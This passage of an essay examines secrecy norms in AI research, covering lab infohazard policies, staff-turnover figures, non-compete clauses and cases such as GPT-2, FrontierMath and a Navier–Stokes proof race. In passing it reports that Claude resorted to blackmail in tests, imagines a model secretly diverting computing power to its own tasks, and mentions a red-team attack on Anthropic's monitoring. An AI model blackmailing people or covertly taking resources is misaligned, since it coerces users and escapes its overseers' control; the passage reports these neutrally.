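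Conjecture published the policy partly so that other organisations would adopt something similar and could then share secrets more confidently. Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Conjecture*, their review of the company's first eight months, reported that by November 2022 many people had praised the policy but no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one. They knew of only one organisation that had one privately.

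*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* noted that Conjecture's policy may have kept some of its research from the public. Some outsiders also doubted that the company would keep to the policy. In *The CEO has been inconsistent over time regarding his position*, critics pointed out that Leahy had gone from founding an organisation devoted to open research to founding one with an extremely restrictive policy, and they feared that Conjecture might change course just as radically. Another participant replied that such criticism discourages people from publicly changing their minds. Both points are reasonable, but someone who shares secrets with a company needs to know that it will keep its promises even if its leader's opinions change.

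### Anthropic's approach to capabilities research

Anthropic develops some of the most advanced models, so its rules matter more than those of a small non-profit. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three categories. Capabilities research makes models generally better at tasks or more efficient to train. "Alignment capabilities" research develops methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" tests whether those methods work and studies what happens inside models. The company said it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

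This rule lets Anthropic use research that it doesn't publish. Anthropic said that capabilities research improves the models its safety researchers study. It also sells access to its models, so outsiders can't tell how much it withholds research for safety rather than to stay competitive.

Anthropic also delayed the release of its model Claude. It trained the first version in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and began to release Claude after the gap between it and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic's restraint therefore weakened as other companies advanced.

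The boundary between the categories is also uncertain. Anthropic's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which it regards as safety research although it also creates economic value. Interpretability belongs to alignment science, but H3's designers credited Anthropic's interpretability research when they proposed a more efficient model. A rule based on categories would miss such cases. According to a second-hand quotation in the forum thread *What organizations other than Conjecture have esp public*, Anthropic considers no research area automatically safe to publish, weighs each release separately and has a formal review procedure for difficult cases.

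### What remains of these policies in 2026

| Organisation | What it chose to withhold | Who decides on release | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Most research results | MIRI, by explicit decision | It has moved its main effort from research to policy and communications |
| Conjecture | Projects that could advance capabilities | Project members, the coordinator and trusted outsiders | The policy is still on its website |
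| Anthropic | Most capabilities research | The company | The 2023 statement is still on its website |

A policy that remains online is only weak evidence that staff still follow it. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* presents publishing the policy as a way to hold the company accountable, but outsiders cannot see the company's lists of secrets or count its leaks. Outsiders can check Anthropic's published papers against its stated rule, but they cannot check the papers it withholds.

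MIRI's 2018 rule matters less now because the organisation's work has changed. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI expected policy and communications to take priority over research, but it did not say it had repealed the rule. MIRI now has a strong reason to show its evidence, because it wants to persuade governments, and its Technical Governance Team publishes its work openly. That work includes a December 2025 analysis of how fast AI algorithms improve and an April 2026 article on detecting secret training runs during a pause in AI development.

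Other organisations have written their own rules. In February 2026, METR published an outline of how it protects confidential information. The next month it reported that an employee had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An outside tester who learns of such weaknesses needs rules about whom to tell, whatever other researchers think about publishing training methods.

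### The dispute over interpretability

Researchers disagree most about work whose main purpose is safety. Those who favour holding back interpretability research argue that understanding a network helps people improve it. In one online exchange, a participant said that if he wanted to build very capable AI as fast as possible, he would do a lot of interpretability research and try to hire Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field. He also pointed out that university machine learning courses often assign Olah's work.

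His opponent replied that courses choose material that is interesting and well presented, which does not necessarily make anyone a better engineer. He thought engineers would instead recommend advice on finding bugs and using software libraries. The two discussed odds for a bet on whether Olah's work would be among the ten items that good engineers recommended most. A survey to settle the bet would measure what engineers find useful, though one influential reader might matter more than hundreds who learned nothing they could apply.

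The opponent argued more broadly that improving the standard training method is difficult even for people trying to do it, so people studying something else will rarely do it by accident. The first participant answered that physicists who studied nuclear fission had not been trying to build weapons either. That example shows that accidental contributions can be enormous, but not that they are common, so an advocate of publication can accept it and still think that most interpretability papers are harmless.

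The opponent also doubted that more than a few individuals each account for even 0.1% of the differences in AI capabilities. The first participant agreed, but said the relevant comparison was between publication norms, which affect everyone's work at once. He guessed that norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10%. If a given capability level were ten years away, 10% faster progress would bring it about eleven months closer. He estimated that this could change the risk of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how dangerous one thinks advanced AI is.

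The opponent then accepted that norms could substantially affect capabilities. He still opposed restrictions because they would also substantially affect interpretability, and he expected the loss to safety to be greater. The disagreement therefore depends on how much a rule would slow each kind of work, which nobody in the exchange had measured. A rule that delayed capabilities by 1% and interpretability by 20% would probably be a mistake, while one with the opposite effects would be very attractive.

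Supporters of publication add that safety research improves when others can examine it. Leahy and colleagues admitted in their review that Conjecture had spent too long polishing its interpretability work. They promised to publish sooner, even if the results were sometimes "stupid", and urged other organisations to share their short experiments. Neel Nanda strongly agreed in the comments. Another commenter, Ben Pace, said he had advised Conjecture to publish its ideas so that he and others could evaluate them.

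Even Leahy and colleagues, whose organisation had the most detailed secrecy policy, wanted interpretability researchers to publish more, with an exception for hazardous information. Their position is consistent if people can reliably recognise the few dangerous results. Soares doubted that people could, because the consequences of an idea may take years to appear.

### Whether secrecy damages judgement

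In 2023 an alignment researcher who had once supported strong secrecy norms argued that the norms had done more harm than good. He still thought someone who found a way to train models a hundred times faster should generally keep quiet about it, but he objected to treating many ordinary ideas as if they were that dangerous.

His central point was that a secret idea gets no criticism. People had often told him they had an extremely hazardous idea, and when they described it, it turned out that others had published it years before, with mixed results. Someone who has decided not to use an idea has little reason to search the literature for it. Even if a search finds nothing, several students may have tried the idea and failed, because scientists rarely publish failures.

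One answer is to consult a few trusted people, as Conjecture did when deciding whether to make private projects public. Consultation can correct false claims of novelty, since an experienced engineer can often recognise an old idea in minutes. The critic replied that a small group of insiders would soon have too many requests and could not supply most of the insights a field needs, because progress usually comes from many people building on each other's work. He argued that if only the machine-learning experts of 2012 had been allowed to learn of later advances, most of the people who made those advances could never have entered the field.

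The critic's experience is good evidence that people overestimate hazards, but not that every claimed hazard is false. If nineteen of every twenty supposedly dangerous ideas are useless or already known, keeping all twenty secret wastes nineteen opportunities for criticism. That could still be worthwhile if the twentieth would do enough damage. His argument is more convincing as a reason to check claims of hazard quickly.

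He also thought that secrecy distorts status. People who claim to have a dangerous idea appear both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can prove them wrong without hearing it, so access to secrets can become a sign of rank. Conjecture had anticipated part of this problem and told staff that access was not a mark of status and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. It also wanted employees to lose "zero social capital" by keeping a secret. That makes honest caution easier, but it makes exaggerating an idea's danger just as easy, especially when the coordinator has to justify refusing a request for secrecy.

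Another complaint was that secrecy slows work and isolates people who cannot discuss it with colleagues. Conjecture acknowledged the emotional strain and also treated it as a security problem, because stressed or lonely people are more likely to reveal secrets. It considered giving employees some open projects alongside secret ones and letting a trusted friend know only the outline of a secret project. A forum reader warned that a research team may finish months later if it has to wait for a busy coordinator whenever it wants to consult someone.

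The critic also argued that refusing to share with colleagues shows distrust, and that solving alignment will require trust. Conjecture's arithmetic is a good reply. Even if everyone is honest, each additional person may make a mistake, so leaving someone off a list need not be an insult. But people may still feel insulted, and a researcher who is repeatedly excluded may stop sharing her own ideas.

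His most serious warning was that leaders could abuse their power. They can defend a decision by citing reasons too dangerous to reveal, keep employees from comparing experiences, or accuse a whistleblower of spreading hazardous information. Conjecture's rules offer some protection, since they don't cover information that is merely embarrassing. They also tell employees to admit, if asked directly, that they are following a secrecy policy, although elsewhere Conjecture advises them to avoid implying that hazardous projects exist. However, the chief executive is also the coordinator who decides whether a leak was intentional. If he is the one accused, his most senior subordinate decides, possibly with outside help.

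In place of strong secrecy norms, the critic proposed that people should call an idea hazardous only if they have strong evidence for all of the following:

- It improves capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading machine-learning conference.
- It works on real systems at large scale.
- Machine-learning researchers do not already know about it.
- It has no particular value for safety.

These conditions would exclude most exaggerated claims, but also some real hazards. The researcher whose training method saves a fifth of the computation cannot meet the second condition, showing that it works at scale, without asking her friend at the AI company to test it. She would then have told someone at the kind of organisation that could use it. The last condition would exempt any finding that also helps safety, which covers most of the cases safety researchers argue about.

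### When newcomers cannot learn the rule

The effective altruism community, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, includes specialists in biosecurity, the effort to prevent biological catastrophes. One member of the community said that senior biosecurity professionals agreed some information was hazardous but had different thresholds for what counted. Junior people couldn't learn the rule by asking, because explaining why a particular idea was dangerous might spread it.

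Newcomers therefore deferred to their seniors or kept to a few ideas everyone considered safe to discuss. One biosecurity researcher complained that people kept asking whether he planned to work on protective equipment or ultraviolet light, as if there were no other options. The staff of Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, were particularly cautious and had little time to explain their reasoning.

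Secrecy also made policies hard to justify. Buying high-grade respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each, and the respirators would last only about five years. A government would want to know which threats justified that expense, but advocates were reluctant to describe them. A professor who sympathised with the community's aims could not see how it hoped to solve the problem without discussing it.

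The account comes from one person and several anonymous commenters, so it cannot show how common these difficulties were. The head of another funder's biosecurity programme agreed that the field was too opaque but thought hazards were only one cause. Lack of time, donors' wishes and public relations also kept people quiet, and these obstacles seemed easier to remove. The original author suggested a cautious written guide and a person whom newcomers could text for advice, but someone would first have to decide what rule these should teach.

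### A shared norm or separate house rules

Many researchers outside the safety community have also supported some form of caution. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). A strong majority thought that machine-learning institutions should review research for possible harms before publication. But they answered before chatbots had made AI a huge business, and supporting institutional review is easier than agreeing to abandon one's own paper.

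AI safety researchers seem to agree that people should not repeat what they learned in confidence, and that nobody should casually publish a discovery that would make AI dramatically more powerful. Conjecture called a leak a breach of trust "in the alignment community as a whole", and even the critic of secrecy norms would generally withhold a hundredfold improvement in training. Neither norm covers a modest improvement that nobody has yet told a researcher to keep secret.

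Such findings are covered only by each organisation's own rules, which lead to different results. MIRI in 2018 would have kept the method that saves a fifth of the computation internal by default. Conjecture would have made it a secret project with a written list of members. Anthropic would probably not have published it but could have used it to train its next model. The critic would have wanted evidence that it worked at scale before anyone called it hazardous. An independent researcher has no employer's policy to follow, and a friend who promises to be careful with her method may be following any of these rules.

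## Growth, staff turnover and commercial pressure in AI, measured

Conjecture thought in 2022 that reputation could protect secrets between organisations because alignment was a small field. By one count, the number of people working on AI safety has nearly tripled since then, and the technical staff of some leading AI companies has grown even faster. Nobody has measured how often these people break confidences, but researchers and data companies have counted workers, papers, arrivals and departures. Those figures help in estimating how many people have something to lose from a bad reputation in the safety community.

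### How many people work on AI safety

In 2025 one researcher listed just over 100 organisations working on AI safety and estimated the full-time staff of each, using an AI search tool to find them and then checking their websites. The estimates totalled about 1,100 people, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same researcher's estimates for 2022 were 300 in technical research and 100 in the other areas.

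If the two totals are comparable, at least 64% of the people working in the field in 2025 had joined in the previous three years. Over that time, the number of possible pairs of people in the field rose from about 80,000 to about 600,000. Most members therefore can't know from experience whether a particular colleague keeps secrets, and have to rely on what others tell them.

The totals may not be quite comparable. In the newer data, the number of policy workers grows roughly linearly from 2010 to 2025. That is hard to reconcile with a fivefold rise in three years, so the 2022 estimate probably missed some of them. Readers also reported both undercounts and overcounts. Someone at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence counted about 18 technical safety staff there, while the list had ten. Someone at a Cambridge centre with 25 people on the list thought that only about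 a quarter of its work was relevant.

One critic expected the count to be too low on balance, because the list left out many Chinese groups and university researchers who don't describe their work as AI safety. The people left out probably also have the weakest ties to the community.

### Who writes the papers

Another team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), based on their titles and abstracts. The model classified 9 papers as AI safety research in 2019, 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026, although the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%, so the growth of the conferences explains little of the increase. The largest topic was interpretability, with 657 papers over the whole period. The boundary between safety and related subjects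 such as fairness is unclear, so a different classifier would give somewhat different totals.

The team then searched the papers' full texts for links to safety organisations, training programmes and funders.

| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers with full text available | 9 | 954 |
| Link to a tracked organisation or funder | 5 | 150 |
| No link found | 4 | 804 |

Nine papers are too few to make the 2019 percentage meaningful, but about 85% of the increase in papers since then came from those with no detected link. The number of linked papers is a lower bound because the search looked only for a chosen list of organisations, and only in the first-page affiliations and the start of the acknowledgements. Even if it missed half of the linked papers in 2026, more than two-thirds of that year's papers would have no link.

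Most of the growth therefore comes from people whom the community's sanctions may not affect. Coefficient Giving appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, about 5% of those searched, and the next largest philanthropic funder appeared in ten. Most of the other authors would not worry about losing the chance of a grant. Some of them may still hope for a job at a safety organisation or an invitation to work with its staff, but a search of their papers wouldn't reveal this.

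### Authors who publish once

A person who writes one safety paper and moves on has little reason to care about a reputation in the field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) identified 20,690 authors of safety or ethics papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 22% had written more than one such paper. Among the 9,634 authors whose papers dealt purely with safety, the figure was 13%.

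The second percentage exaggerates how briefly safety researchers stay in the field. An author who writes many papers is likely to touch on ethics in at least one of them, and then no longer counts as a pure safety author. People who first published in 2025 also had little time to publish again, and the count excludes preprints and forum posts, where much safety work appears. Still, it suggests that a large share of the people who publish on safety don't stay long.

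Turnover is also high in computer science as a whole. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) traced everyone who posted a computer science paper on the preprint server arXiv. The number of active authors nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, to about 309,000. Of those active in 2021, 56% posted nothing in the field in 2025, and two-thirds of the 2025 authors had first posted there after 2021.

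About three-quarters of the newcomers who joined between 2010 and 2024 had published elsewhere before, so many had already learned a field's customs, which may have differed from those of their new field. Company researchers who stopped publishing because their employer forbade it would also count as inactive, even if they still worked on AI and talked to the same friends.

Li and colleagues also found that first-time computer science authors were 1.37 times as likely to publish again within three years if they wrote their first paper with an established author. This may be because established authors choose promising partners. But if working with an established author keeps people in the field, mentoring programmes such as MATS could also help with secrecy, by giving newcomers someone to teach them the norms and a reason to follow them.

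### Arrivals and departures at AI companies

The fullest figures on AI companies come from Zeki Data, a British business that tracks technical workers and sells data on them. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's analysis of 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. Zeki compiled the data from public information in August 2026, leaving out managers, executives and interns, and may have missed some people. It advertises its dataset as the most accurate ever created in its area (Zeki Data, 2025), but the dataset is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check this.

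According to Zeki, research and engineering staff have grown by an average of 97% a year at OpenAI since 2022, 152% at Anthropic and 27% at Google DeepMind. These rates set a minimum for the share of newcomers. If a company's staff grows in a year from *N* to *N*(1 + *g*), at least *gN* of the people there at the end must have arrived during the year. Their share of the staff is at least

*g*/(1 + *g*)

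This share is 49% for OpenAI (0.97/1.97) and 60% for Anthropic (1.52/2.52). It is higher if the company also replaced people who left.

The table also includes retention rates from the venture capital firm SignalFire, as reported in Fortune (2025) and TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Each rate is the proportion of people a company hired between 2021 and early 2023 who still worked there two years later.

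| Company | Average annual growth since 2022 | Minimum share who arrived within a year | Arrivals per departure | Still there after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 97% | 49% | 5.7 in 2025 | 67% |
| Anthropic | 152% | 60% | 22 in 2025 | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 21% | About 12 in mid-2023, about 2 in mid-2026 | 78% |

The minimum shares apply to a year of average growth. If OpenAI had grown at half its average rate, at least a third of its technical staff would still be new.

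Both sources suggest that staff leave OpenAI faster than Anthropic, though the sources cover different people and years and can be compared only roughly. If OpenAI grew at its average rate in 2025 and gained 5.7 people for each one it lost, its departures that year equalled about 21% of its starting staff. The same calculation gives 7% for Anthropic. SignalFire's retention rates imply annual losses of about 18% at OpenAI and 11% at Anthropic.

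If one round of trade lasts a year, all these rates are below the one-in-three chance of departure that ended honest trade in the earlier example. Arrivals change these companies more than departures do. Suppose the researcher with the cheaper training method asks her friend whether people on his team keep secrets. He can answer from experience only about colleagues he has known for a while, and at a company growing like Anthropic, most of the technical staff may have joined since the previous year.

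These figures cover all technical staff, and safety teams may differ. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), departures from OpenAI were weighted towards people interested in safety, who mostly went to Anthropic or new ventures. If that is right, the averages understate turnover among OpenAI's safety researchers, though the paper gives no rate.

### DeepMind's limits on publication

Commercial pressure has changed what companies let their researchers publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company had tightened its review of papers. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the change to DeepMind's wish to protect its lead over competitors. Some generative AI papers that the company considered strategic now had to wait six months before publication.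 Researchers also found it harder to publish work that revealed valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in DeepMind's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

The embargo would not stop DeepMind from immediately using a cheaper training method, and the same review could delay a paper about a dangerous flaw in one of its models.

The stricter rules may also have encouraged people to leave. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's balance of arrivals and departures had worsened as the rules tightened. Current and former staff also gave other reasons, including higher pay elsewhere, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public, so nobody can tell how much the publication rules mattered. If the rules did contribute, they kept some methods out of journals but also helped push out staff who knew other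 methods.

Companies have also become less open about the models they sell. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) links the decline to AI's change from a research discipline into a commercial market. AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and carbon involved in its training in its 2024 reporting, but not in 2025. A founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explained that figures for computation and model size could help competitors infer its methods. Companies said they hid their training data because someone might deliberately corrupt it. Rai thought that a similar turn towards commerce had caused biologists' sharing norms to collapse after the Bayh-Dole Act.

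### Do companies hoard safety research?

The damage would be greater if companies withheld methods that make AI safer. In 2025 a participant in the MATS programme argued that they might do so for commercial gain. If only one company knew how to make its models reliable, it could use this to win customers or satisfy regulators, while its rivals built equally powerful models without the method. The participant was confident that leading companies kept some safety research to themselves but much less sure why.

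A 2025 study found that companies developing self-driving cars were reluctant to share crash data, partly because they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The comparison with AI depends on whether AI customers care about the risks that worry safety researchers as directly as buyers of self-driving cars care about crashes.

One commenter doubted this because customers will pay for a model that doesn't make mistakes in their accounts, but the risk that a model causes a global catastrophe falls on everyone, whichever company they buy from. A method that only prevents catastrophes would therefore bring in few extra sales, and its owner would have little reason to hoard it. The MATS participant replied that the same methods often serve both purposes. For example, a model that secretly diverts computing power to its own tasks costs its owner money and may also signal much greater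 danger. On this view, companies have most reason to hoard techniques for controlling models in everyday use, some of which might also help prevent a catastrophe.

Publishing can also damage a company's reputation. After Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, another commenter complained that many news articles had vilified Claude and that Anthropic was suffering for its openness. Yet companies still publish a good deal. In the count of conference papers, DeepMind researchers appeared on 107 safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51, including papers that outsiders led. There is no count of withheld work, so these figures can't show whether companies keep back the most useful tenth of their research.

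### Non-compete clauses

Companies also use contracts to stop knowledge leaving with their staff. A non-compete clause bars a former employee from joining a rival for some time. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes DeepMind employees who had to wait months on full pay before joining a rival, and some senior researchers who had to wait a year. Google called its contracts standard and said it used non-competes selectively. One former employee said a year is "forever in AI" and asked who would hire someone who couldn't start sooner.

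The wait works because knowledge about AI goes out of date quickly. An engineer who knows a rival's training method may have little to offer a year later. But the clause doesn't prevent him from describing the method to a friend, which is easy and leaves no trace. It also doesn't slow the spread of lasting hazards, such as a weapon design, which may be just as dangerous after a year.

Whether such clauses can be enforced also depends on where people live. California doesn't enforce them, and some British researchers considered moving there to escape theirs. Britain allows them if they are reasonable, but on 9 October 2026 the prime minister promised legislation to stop them holding back innovation or hiring by start-ups. The government gave no details of what the law would do (Crane, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). Financial and consulting lobbies want it to reform the clauses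 instead of abolishing them (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects employers to respond to a ban with longer "gardening leave", during which people who have resigned stay on the payroll but don't work.

Non-disparagement clauses interfere directly with informal norms. In autumn 2026 some DeepMind researchers in Britain protested against a contract term that banned them from disparaging the company for life. They had looked at their contracts after two colleagues resigned over its military work. The researchers feared that the ban could silence warnings about AI risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Google promised to drop its post-employment restrictions for new hires but left existing contracts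 unchanged. Chefs and comedians enforce their norms mainly through gossip, but a former employee bound by such a clause cannot safely tell others that the company misused information shared in confidence.

### A trade-secret lawsuit

In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former xAI employees had taken confidential information to new jobs there, including source code for its chatbot Grok. A federal judge dismissed the first version of the case in February 2026 and the revised version on 15 June, this time without allowing xAI to try again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer Xuechen Li to misuse its secrets, or that he revealed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him.

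Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. The ruling therefore doesn't settle what anybody told a new colleague. Even a company with lawyers and access to its own computer records could not build a case about what a rival had received. A researcher at a small non-profit who suspects that someone repeated her idea would have far less evidence.

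Unlike gossip, a court can still order a company to pay damages, so the threat of a lawsuit may deter people even if few lawsuits succeed. But trade-secret law, like the chefs' norms, does not stop owners from publishing their own dangerous methods.

### What people take with them when they move

High turnover need not destroy norms, because most people who leave an AI company stay in AI. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. People who move still know their old colleagues, and often move with them. In the summer of 2026, two researchers who had worked on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, followed their colleague John Jumper to Anthropic. People who may want to return to a former employer also have a reason to keep its secrets.

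There is some evidence that people carry an organisation's habits with them when they change jobs. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) used job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI workers' moves among 16,000 American firms. It found that the benefit of hiring these workers depends on the kind of organisation they come from, and that flat, lean firms produce generalists who pass on more knowledge. *Pathways to AGI* describes the developers of the most advanced AI as an insular group with a single culture, despite constant movement between companies. Such a group could keep its norms even if every company replaced half its staff.

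But the same research shows that people take knowledge with them when they change employers. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which firms gained technical know-how by hiring engineers from more knowledgeable employers, and could learn less when moves were restricted. Neither study measured whether people who moved kept confidences, so they provide better evidence that people carry secrets to new employers than that they remain discreet.

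A shared culture also helps only if it includes discretion. *Pathways to AGI* describes agreement about how to build AI and which risks matter, but people can share those beliefs and still talk freely about training methods. The insular group is also easier to find among long-serving researchers than among the newcomers who make up much of OpenAI and Anthropic, or the hundreds of authors with no visible tie to a safety organisation.

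High pay weakens the group's influence even over its established members. *AI Spillover is Different* cites reports that Meta offered leading researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million in 2025. Few people receive such offers, but those who do are among the best informed. Employers also don't always hold bad publicity against a new hire. When a researcher left the start-up Thinking Machines in January 2026, anonymous sources accused him of unethical conduct. Fortune (2026) printed a response that read, "We do not share these concerns." The accusation may have been unfounded, but an employer that badly wants to hire someone has a strong incentive to believe that.

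If the friend who knows the researcher's cheaper training method moves to a rival company, he is still her friend and may still keep his promise. But her secret is now at a second company, where his colleagues have promised her nothing, and his old team may still have the notes.

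## Cases that tested informal agreements in AI

The closest evidence on whether AI researchers keep each other's secrets comes from a few public cases in which people relied on an informal understanding and somebody tested it. Breaches are more likely to be reported than kept promises, because they often anger a colleague, so these cases can show how informal agreements fail but not how often.

### GPT-2 and the copy that stayed private

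In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It published a paper and a much smaller version but withheld the full model, fearing that people would use it for spam, impersonation and false news. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss the risks. The policy bound only OpenAI's staff, since nobody outside the company had promised to wait.

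Connor Leahy, later Conjecture's chief executive, was then a student in Munich with free computing time from Google. In June he announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 model and would release it on 1 July. He changed his mind after talking to staff at OpenAI and to Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at MIRI. In an essay explaining the decision, Leahy argued that some later model would be very dangerous, even if GPT-2 was not, and that by then researchers needed to be in the habit of waiting when a developer raised a safety concern.

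Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two master's students at Brown University, released their own copy on 22 August. They reasoned that many others could do the same, and that researchers needed large models to learn how to detect machine-written text. They had broken no promise and do not seem to have been punished. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

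Leahy's restraint therefore delayed a public copy by about seven weeks. He probably gave up little, because his version turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's. But the case is a rare recorded example of an outsider accepting a norm of caution, and conversation alone persuaded him. Shlegeris and OpenAI could talk to Leahy because he had announced his plans in advance, and they would have had no such chance with someone who posted a model without notice.

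### FrontierMath and a spoken promise

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, released the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. It contained several hundred new mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days, and the models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. The benchmark can't reliably measure a model's ability if the model has already seen the answers, so Epoch had contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email.

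Many contributors did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work or that it could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract with OpenAI prevented Epoch from telling them. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. The arrangement attracted wide attention only in January 2025, after a contractor complained about it on LessWrong.

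Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about OpenAI's role. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping some problems back to test models independently. A written contract kept OpenAI's role confidential, but everyone who relied on the test scores had only the verbal agreement about training.

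No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke that promise. Epoch's lead mathematician said he personally believed the score was genuine but could not vouch for it before an independent test. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing time, so the gap does not show that it cheated. Outsiders can learn little from scores. They would probably have discovered training on the problems only if an employee had revealed it, or if a model had done far worse on problems OpenAI had never seen.

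Epoch bore the sanctions for the secrecy, although OpenAI had wanted it. Several contributors said they might not have taken part if they had known about OpenAI's access, and Epoch had to apologise publicly. This harmed Epoch because it depends on mathematicians' willingness to write problems for it, whereas OpenAI depended on them much less.

### The founding of Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two other former Epoch researchers, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, announced Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise office tasks. Its stated aim is to automate all work in the economy.

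Many people in the safety community had regarded Epoch as a neutral source of evidence about AI, and funders worried about AI risk had paid for much of its research. Both groups seem to have assumed that Epoch's staff would not use what they learned there to speed up AI. As far as the public record shows, nobody had asked the founders to promise this, and they took expertise with them but no secrets. Anyone could find much of that expertise in Epoch's published reports.

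The community reacted with public criticism. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, saw the announcement as confirmation that Epoch's research had contributed to capabilities work. The founders argued that automation would make people enormously richer, so they believed they were doing good. Their backers included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic. According to press reports that September, Anthropic was already working with the company.

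The safety community could withhold its approval and grants, but Mechanize's founders no longer needed either. They needed people at AI companies, some of which also employ safety researchers, and a group can't exclude someone its own members' employers want to hire or pay.

Besiroglu's departure also shows a weakness of spoken agreements. He had told the public about OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath, and three months later he no longer worked at Epoch. An unwritten promise can become unclear when the people who negotiated it leave, even if everyone involved is honest.

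### A rumour about the Millennium Prize problems

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on this and related problems for almost a year. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, extensively.

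In August they proved that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They verified the proof in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, and planned to write a readable version before announcing the result.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had no agreement with OpenAI about who would work on what. They were customers, so they could expect the company to follow its own rules on using their data. They probably also hoped, as mathematicians, that anyone who heard about their progress would let them finish. But nobody had stated that hope as a rule, and OpenAI's researchers may not have shared it.

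| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge have their breakthrough |
| 22 August | They have an Euler proof checked in Lean |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that somebody has solved two Millennium Prize problems, and starts work on all the open ones |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents solve Navier–Stokes, about 88 hours after the first of them started |
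| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof in Lean and talks to Buckmaster |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their results, with a statement by Buckmaster |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the agents worked. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved an Euler problem with no outside force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The group that found the Navier–Stokes solution had about 10,000 agents running at once. In *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Mills (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of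 dollars".

Contrary to the rumour that started these events, Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them to propose a joint announcement.

### Buckmaster's complaint and OpenAI's reply

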